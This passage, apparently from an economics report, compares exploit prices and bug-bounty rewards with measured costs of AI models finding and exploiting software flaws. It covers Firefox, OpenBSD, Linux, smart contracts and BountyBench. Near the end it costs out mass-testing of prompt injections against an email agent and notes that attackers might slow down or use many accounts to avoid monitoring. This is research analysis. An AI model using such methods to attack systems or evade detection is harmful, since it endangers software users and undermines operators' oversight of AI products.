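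He then checked which exploits appeared in the security company Symantec's records of attacks in the wild. Of the 78 that had been on sale long enough to count, 66 appeared. Among packages that attracted similar interest on the forum and used flaws of similar severity, doubling the price was associated with about half the odds of an attack. If a cheap exploit had an 83% chance of appearing in Symantec's records, a similar one at twice the price would have a 71% chance. This is a correlation, but it is plausible that criminals use what they can afford. A low price may therefore be more useful as a warning of many attacks than as a measure of what the exploit cost to make.

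The link between low prices and frequent use should hold for prompt injections too. The gradual fall in price with age depends on users who are slow to install patches, so it should apply mainly to agents that people don't update. The price of an injection against a hosted agent would probably drop suddenly, then recover if someone found a new wording.

### Rewards set by the possible loss

Some programs on Immunefi, a bounty platform for digital-currency software, make no attempt to price difficulty. They pay 10% of the funds a flaw affects, up to $500,000. If $F$ is the amount at risk, the reward is

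$$\min(0.1F,\ \$500{,}000)$$

Suppose two lending services copy the same faulty line of code, and a researcher finds the error in each after a day's work. One holds $300,000 and the other $4 million.

| Funds at risk | Work to find the flaw | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | One day | $30,000 |
| $4 million | One day | $400,000 |

The same flaw earns more than 13 times as much at the larger service. If customers deposit another $300,000 with the smaller service overnight, its reward doubles. The reward stops rising once $5 million is at risk, so a flaw that puts $50 million at risk earns no more than one at that threshold. Up to the cap, the reward rises with the possible loss, as in the optimal-bounty model of Gal-Or and colleagues, but here the rule is public, so anyone can calculate the reward.

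A company could use the same rule for an AI agent that makes payments. The reward for the same injection might then be $2,000 if the account holds $20,000 and $500,000 if it holds $5 million.

Rewards like these could still help researchers measure how hard flaws are to find, because the rewards vary for reasons unrelated to that difficulty. If many services run nearly identical code but hold very different sums, a study could compare how many people search each service and how soon they find the same flaw. The study would have to account for thieves, who are also attracted to the services with the most money.

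## Measured costs of finding and building exploits with AI

Bounty records rarely include the hours a finder worked, but running a language model produces a bill. Researchers have used models to search for flaws in browsers, operating systems and digital-currency software, and have published some of the costs. These figures make it possible to compare the cost of producing an attack with the price of one, although they cover only part of the work.

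### The parts of the cost

Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of a search for flaws into five parts:

$$C_{total} = C_G + C_V + C_I + C_R + C_T$$

As in their formula for the cost of a finding, $C_G$ is the cost of generating candidate reports and $C_V$ the cost of checking them. $C_I$ covers proving that a flaw has an impact, $C_R$ preparing a fix with its tests, and $C_T$ handling the report, which includes reviewing and shipping the fix. If each candidate costs $g$ to generate and takes $h_v$ hours to check at an hourly cost of $w_v$, the number of candidates cancels out of the formula:

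$$C_{finding} = \frac{g + h_v w_v}{\pi_s}$$

Here $\pi_s$ is again the share of candidates that prove genuine. In an invented base case, 1,000 candidates cost $5 each to generate, and each takes half an hour to check at $150 an hour. Generating them costs $5,000 and checking them costs $75,000. If 10% are genuine, each genuine finding costs $800, of which $50 is for the model. Each later row of the table changes one thing from this case.

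| Change | Cost per finding |
|---|---|
| None | $800 |
| The model is free | $750 |
| Checking takes five minutes | $175 |
| Half the candidates are genuine | $160 |
| Only 1% of the candidates are genuine | $8,000 |

A cheaper model barely changes the cost here, while a more accurate one cuts it by 80%. Confirming flaws with an automatic test instead of a person would save nearly as much as the more accurate model.

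An attacker also needs an exploit. If proving impact takes a day's work, or $1,200, for each of the 100 findings, this step adds $120,000 and brings the total to $200,000. If 20 of the findings are exploitable, that is $10,000 per exploitable flaw. A defender can skip proving impact but has to fix every flaw. If preparing and handling each fix costs $1,500, the total is $2,300 per repaired flaw. Both figures are far more than the $50 spent on the model.

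### What the published bills cover

Most of the measured costs come from Anthropic, which sells the models it tested and has an interest in showing they are capable. Anthropic describes searching the Firefox browser for security flaws with Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives costs for a stronger model that Anthropic at first released only to selected partners. Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested agents on smart contracts, programs that hold and move digital currency automatically.

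| Task | Model bill | Result | Missing from the bill | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known Firefox flaws, several hundred attempts (Opus 4.6) | About $4,000 | Two crude exploits | Getting past the sandbox, which the test environment lacked | Anthropic |
| Searching the operating system OpenBSD, 1,000 runs (Mythos) | Under $20,000 | Several dozen findings | People's time to check and report them | Carlini and colleagues |
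| Searching the video software FFmpeg, several hundred runs (Mythos) | About $10,000 | Several important flaws | The same, and any exploit | Carlini and colleagues |
| Exploiting one known Linux flaw (Mythos) | Under $1,000 | Full control, starting from an ordinary user account | Finding the flaw, and failed attempts on others | Carlini and colleagues |
| Exploiting two known Linux flaws together (Mythos) | Under $2,000 | The same | The same | Carlini and colleagues |
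| Searching 2,849 smart contracts (GPT-5) | $3,476 | Two exploits | Researchers' time to build the agent and choose the contracts | Xiao and colleagues |

These costs don't include delivering an attack to a victim or keeping an exploit working. Upkeep would matter for the Linux exploits, because Carlini and colleagues say that recompiling the system with different settings would probably break them.

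The Firefox search shows how much checking can matter. Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 files in two weeks, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, of which 22 were vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues therefore put the genuine share at 19.6%. But Carlini and colleagues say all 112 were real bugs, so the other 90 presumably had no security consequences. Mozilla had invited Anthropic to send everything in bulk without validating each report, which moved much of the sorting to Mozilla.

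Anthropic doesn't say what that search cost, but it says that finding flaws was an order of magnitude cheaper than exploiting them. The two exploits cost about $2,000 each, which would put the cost of finding a flaw at roughly $200. Pesoli and colleagues assume $5,000 to $20,000 for the model and $5,600 to $56,000 for checking, which works out to about $480 to $3,450 per vulnerability. Mozilla's average bounty in the browser study by Finifter and colleagues was $3,000, within that range. This is mild evidence that Mozilla's price was near the cost of discovery, but the bounty figure is more than a decade old and the range rests on guesses.

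The cost of finding a flaw in the OpenBSD search differs by a factor of 400 depending on whether one counts a single run or the whole search. The run that found the most serious flaw, which lets an attacker crash any machine that answers over the network, cost under $50. Nobody could have known in advance which run that would be, so an attacker who wanted a flaw that serious should expect to spend closer to the full $20,000. If any finding would do, and the "several dozen" findings number 24 to 48, Pesoli and colleagues put the maximum average cost at $417 to $833 per finding. These figures cover finding flaws, not building exploits, and crashing a machine is much less useful to a spy than reading its files.

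The Linux figures also leave out failures. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos a list of 100 known flaws, and it picked 40 as potentially exploitable. It succeeded on more than half of those, and they wrote up two that showed its abilities well. If each of the 40 attempts cost $1,000 to $2,000 and 21 worked, each success cost about $1,900 to $3,800. That is still well below the roughly $12,700 in labour implied by RAND's median of 22 days to build an exploit and the salary it assumed, though RAND's exploits were for different software and Mythos had published descriptions of the flaws.

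Mythos also failed to exploit any of the remotely triggerable flaws it found in Linux, even after several thousand scans, because of Linux's layered defences. An attacker would value a remote exploit more. At $20 a scan, the average in the OpenBSD search, 3,000 scans would cost $60,000. This failure is better evidence of a strong defence than most unclaimed bounties are, since Anthropic knows how hard the model searched. But it shows only what one model could do in the spring of 2026, and a person working with that model might have succeeded.

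Firefox exploits show how quickly such results go out of date. On the test in which Opus 4.6 produced two exploits, Mythos produced 181. Carlini and colleagues don't give the cost of the Mythos test, but even at $40,000, ten times the cost of the earlier one, each exploit would have cost about $220 instead of $2,000. As before, the test left out the sandbox, so each exploit is only one part of a complete chain. Brokers' prices for complete chains wouldn't necessarily fall in proportion, especially while few sellers could use the model.

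### What Mozilla spent on repairs

Mozilla later used Mythos to find 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. The company fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases. Mozilla hasn't published what this cost. If the work took the equivalent of 25 people for a month, at RAND's assumed $210,000 a year per employee, it would have cost about $440,000, or a little over $1,000 per fix, which an attacker with the same model wouldn't have to spend.

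Mozilla rates a bug high-severity when it causes a dangerous kind of crash, and generally doesn't spend time finding out whether anyone could exploit it, so the 180 high-severity bugs shouldn't be counted as 180 exploits. Some of the bugs were sandbox escapes, and when looking for those, the model could assume that an attacker had already taken over the sandboxed part of the browser. Mozilla's bounty has similar rules, so its reward for a sandbox escape also pays for only one part of an attack.

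Only 41 of April's 423 fixes, or under 10%, came from outside reports. In the older study, 24% of patched Firefox flaws came from the bounty. If companies find most of their flaws themselves, bounties will put prices on only a small and probably unusual share of them. The average payout could then rise because only difficult flaws are left, or fall because Mozilla needs outsiders less.

Mozilla's logs also record failed attacks, which a bounty would not reveal because researchers who fail normally submit nothing. Researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by tampering with shared templates that the browser's trusted code relies on. Mozilla responded by locking those templates by default instead of fixing each case. In the logs, engineers saw the models try this kind of escape many times and fail, which is evidence that the defence worked.

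### Costs and rewards for the same flaws

In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on rebuilt versions of 25 software systems. These contained 40 flaws for which companies had paid bounties of between $10 and $30,485. An agent had up to three attempts at each of three tasks. The first was to find a flaw without being told where to look and prove it with an exploit. The second was to exploit a flaw after receiving a description of it, and the third was to repair the flaw without breaking the software.

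| Task | Best score | Flaws out of 40 | Value of the matching awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 12.5% | 5 | $3,720 |
| Exploit | 67.5% | 27 | Not priced |
| Repair | 90% | 36 | $14,422 |

The best agents exploited more than five times as many flaws as they found, so finding flaws was harder than exploiting them for the models of early 2025. The five flaws that the best searcher found were worth an average of $744 each, so they can't have included the one that had earned $30,485. This fits the idea that flaws with larger bounties are harder to find, but five successes are too few to establish it.

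The dollar values are what companies once paid people, so they don't measure what the agents spent. They also exclude reports that companies rejected, because Zhang and colleagues chose flaws that had earned a bounty. The scores are also out of date. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that, for 21 of 41 known flaws, Mythos built an exploit that took full control of the program that runs web pages' code in Chrome. A broker would pay extra for one of these exploits because it worked almost every time, while the public exploits for that flaw worked only some of the time.

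The smart contract study measured both what its attacks cost and what they would have earned. In October 2025, GPT-5 searched 2,849 recently deployed contracts at an average of $1.22 each and found two it could exploit. The agents stole only simulated money. Including the failed runs, each exploit cost an average of $1,738 and would have brought in $1,847, for a profit of $109. At the average cost per run, the two successful runs cost $2.44 together, and the other $3,474 went to searching contracts where the agent found nothing.

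Xiao and colleagues expect the cost of finding and building exploits with AI to fall sharply. They calculate that newer Claude models could produce about 3.4 times as many successful exploits as models from six months earlier on the same computing budget. But that figure is based on successful runs, which made up a tiny part of the study's total cost. Attackers would save more by skipping contracts that are unlikely to have a flaw. The study had already used simple filters to narrow 9.4 million contracts to 2,849.

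An honest researcher would have lost money on the same search, while a thief would have made a small profit. Some digital-currency programs pay bounties of 10% of the funds at risk. Under that rule, the two flaws would have earned about $370, but the search cost $3,476. Nobody would have run it for the bounty money, even though each attack cost less than $2,000.

The study also found little connection between an exploit's difficulty and its value. One of the flaws was worth about $2,500 in October but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when the contract held more money. Across the 405 previously robbed contracts the researchers collected, none of their measures of complexity correlated meaningfully with how much an attacker could steal. Cheng and colleagues report that by May 2026, Mythos could take $35 million from 12 such contracts in simulation. Real attackers had already robbed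 those contracts, so the test leaves out the cost of searching contracts with nothing to steal.

The cost of running a model may soon limit what sellers can charge for exploits of flaws that are already public. On the Russian forum Allodi studied, the median price of an exploit for a known flaw was around $2,000, which is about the upper limit of what it cost to run Mythos for the harder Linux exploit. A criminal with access to a similar model would have little reason to pay much more. The work can also be fast. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos produced its first demonstration exploit for a disclosed flaw in the core of Windows within 31 minutes. Secret flaws are different because their price also covers the search for the flaw and the months in which no patch exists.

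### How the buyers responded

Companies' total spending on bug bounties has gone up, although they might be expected to pay less for each flaw if flaws are cheaper to find. Google paid a record of more than $17 million in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024, according to Pesoli and colleagues. *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Microsoft also paid a record amount, shared among 562 researchers, and links the record to AI-assisted reporting and growing participation.

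A total can rise for several reasons, because it is the product of three numbers:

$$\text{total} = \text{researchers paid} \times \text{flaws per researcher} \times \text{average payout}$$

Microsoft's figures come to about $35,600 per researcher. If it paid $25 million next year to 700 researchers, the amount per person would hardly change, and the increase in the total would come from paying more people. If it paid $25 million to 562 researchers, each would receive about $44,500 on average. Each might have found more flaws because AI made searching cheaper, or Microsoft might have raised its rewards. An outsider would need the number of flaws to tell which.

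At least one cause of the increase in Google's payouts is unrelated to AI. The higher rewards in its main program applied for only about half of 2024 but for all of 2025. According to data from Wang and colleagues, that program paid about $53,000 a month before the change and $202,000 a month after it. Six more months at the higher rate would add about $890,000, or nearly a fifth of the rise in Google's total, even if people found flaws no faster in 2025 than in late 2024.

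In April 2026, Google changed its rewards and bonuses for Chrome and Android to favour the reports it considered most useful. Pesoli and colleagues see this as the market adjusting now that possible flaws are cheap to find. They expect companies to pay less for an unconfirmed flaw and more for a report with a reliable demonstration, a test and a proposed fix. This is plausible, and it fits SecurityWeek's account of cuts to some Chrome rewards amid a surge of AI-driven reports. But Google could have made those cuts either because genuine flaws had become cheaper to find or because it was spending too much time on bad reports.

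Bad reports can lead a company to change its rewards even when its software hasn't changed. Checking a report for half an hour at $150 an hour costs $75. If 10% of reports are valid, as with Meta's Muse, the company spends $750 on checking for each valid report. If people use AI tools to submit many plausible but invalid reports, and only 2% are valid, that rises to $3,750. A small project that pays $500 per flaw would then spend more than seven times as much on checking as on rewards. It might sensibly cut the reward to discourage casual reports, or close the program. Neither decision would be evidence of how hard its software is to attack.

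In open-source projects, volunteers often do the checking in their own time, so its cost doesn't appear in any budget. Pesoli and colleagues propose that companies that depend on this software should search it for flaws themselves and deliver validated findings with candidate fixes. Mozilla's experience suggests that better tools can help. Mozilla says AI-written reports were known as unwanted slop only a few months earlier, and it credits the improvement to stronger models and a system that tests each suspected flaw by running code. A project without such a system would still have to do that testing by hand.

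The effect of budgets is harder to separate from the other causes. A company with a fixed annual budget has to lower its average payout when valid reports increase, while one worried about a breach may raise both its budget and its rewards. Cheaper discovery alone can't explain why Microsoft cut its rewards for prompt injections and OpenAI raised its rewards for security flaws.

### Measuring the cost of a prompt injection

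The same formula can estimate the cost of an injection, and checking the results should be much cheaper. For memory flaws like those in OpenBSD, a tool automatically confirms that the program misused its memory, so Carlini and colleagues could run a thousand searches without a person reading every result. Logic flaws have no such near-perfect test, because someone has to decide what the program should have done. An injection that steals data can be tested as simply as a memory flaw, by checking whether the data arrives.

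If a model wrote 1,000 hidden instructions at two cents each, and an attacker tried each one 20 times on his own copy of an email agent at five cents a try, he would spend $1,020 in total. The results would depend on how many of the instructions work reliably.

| Share that work | Working injections expected | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | About $20 |
| 0.5% | 5 | About $200 |
| 0.05% | 0.5 | About $2,000 |

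Because so little human labour is involved, the cost rises in direct proportion to the agent's resistance. Bounties can't show this, since Microsoft's maximum bounty would be $8,000 in every row. The main things left out of the cost would be the expert's time setting up the test and the effect of any monitoring that detects an account sending thousands of attacks. To avoid detection, a careful attacker might have to work slowly or use many accounts, which could cost more than the model.

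A fair comparison of cost and reward needs both figures for the same attack. Anthropic's jailbreak prizes come fairly close because some finders reported their hours, but jailbreaks are not the kind of attack this report covers. Meta's $90,000 award for the fake tool messages is for the right kind of attack, but the finder's hours are unknown.

BountyBench's method could be used to measure what it costs to find a prompt injection. A company could take ten injections it has already paid for and restore the versions of the agent on which they worked. It would then give an attacking model the same access each finder had, but not the finder's report, and record the full cost, including failed attempts. The model must not have seen descriptions of the attacks in its training data, or it would repeat them instead of searching. If an injection that earned $90,000 and one that earned $500 both cost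 about $200 to rediscover, the difference in rewards would have little to do with difficulty. If the first cost $36,000 instead, both costs and rewards would differ by a factor of 180, and the rewards would have tracked the cost of finding the attacks, at least when a model does the searching.
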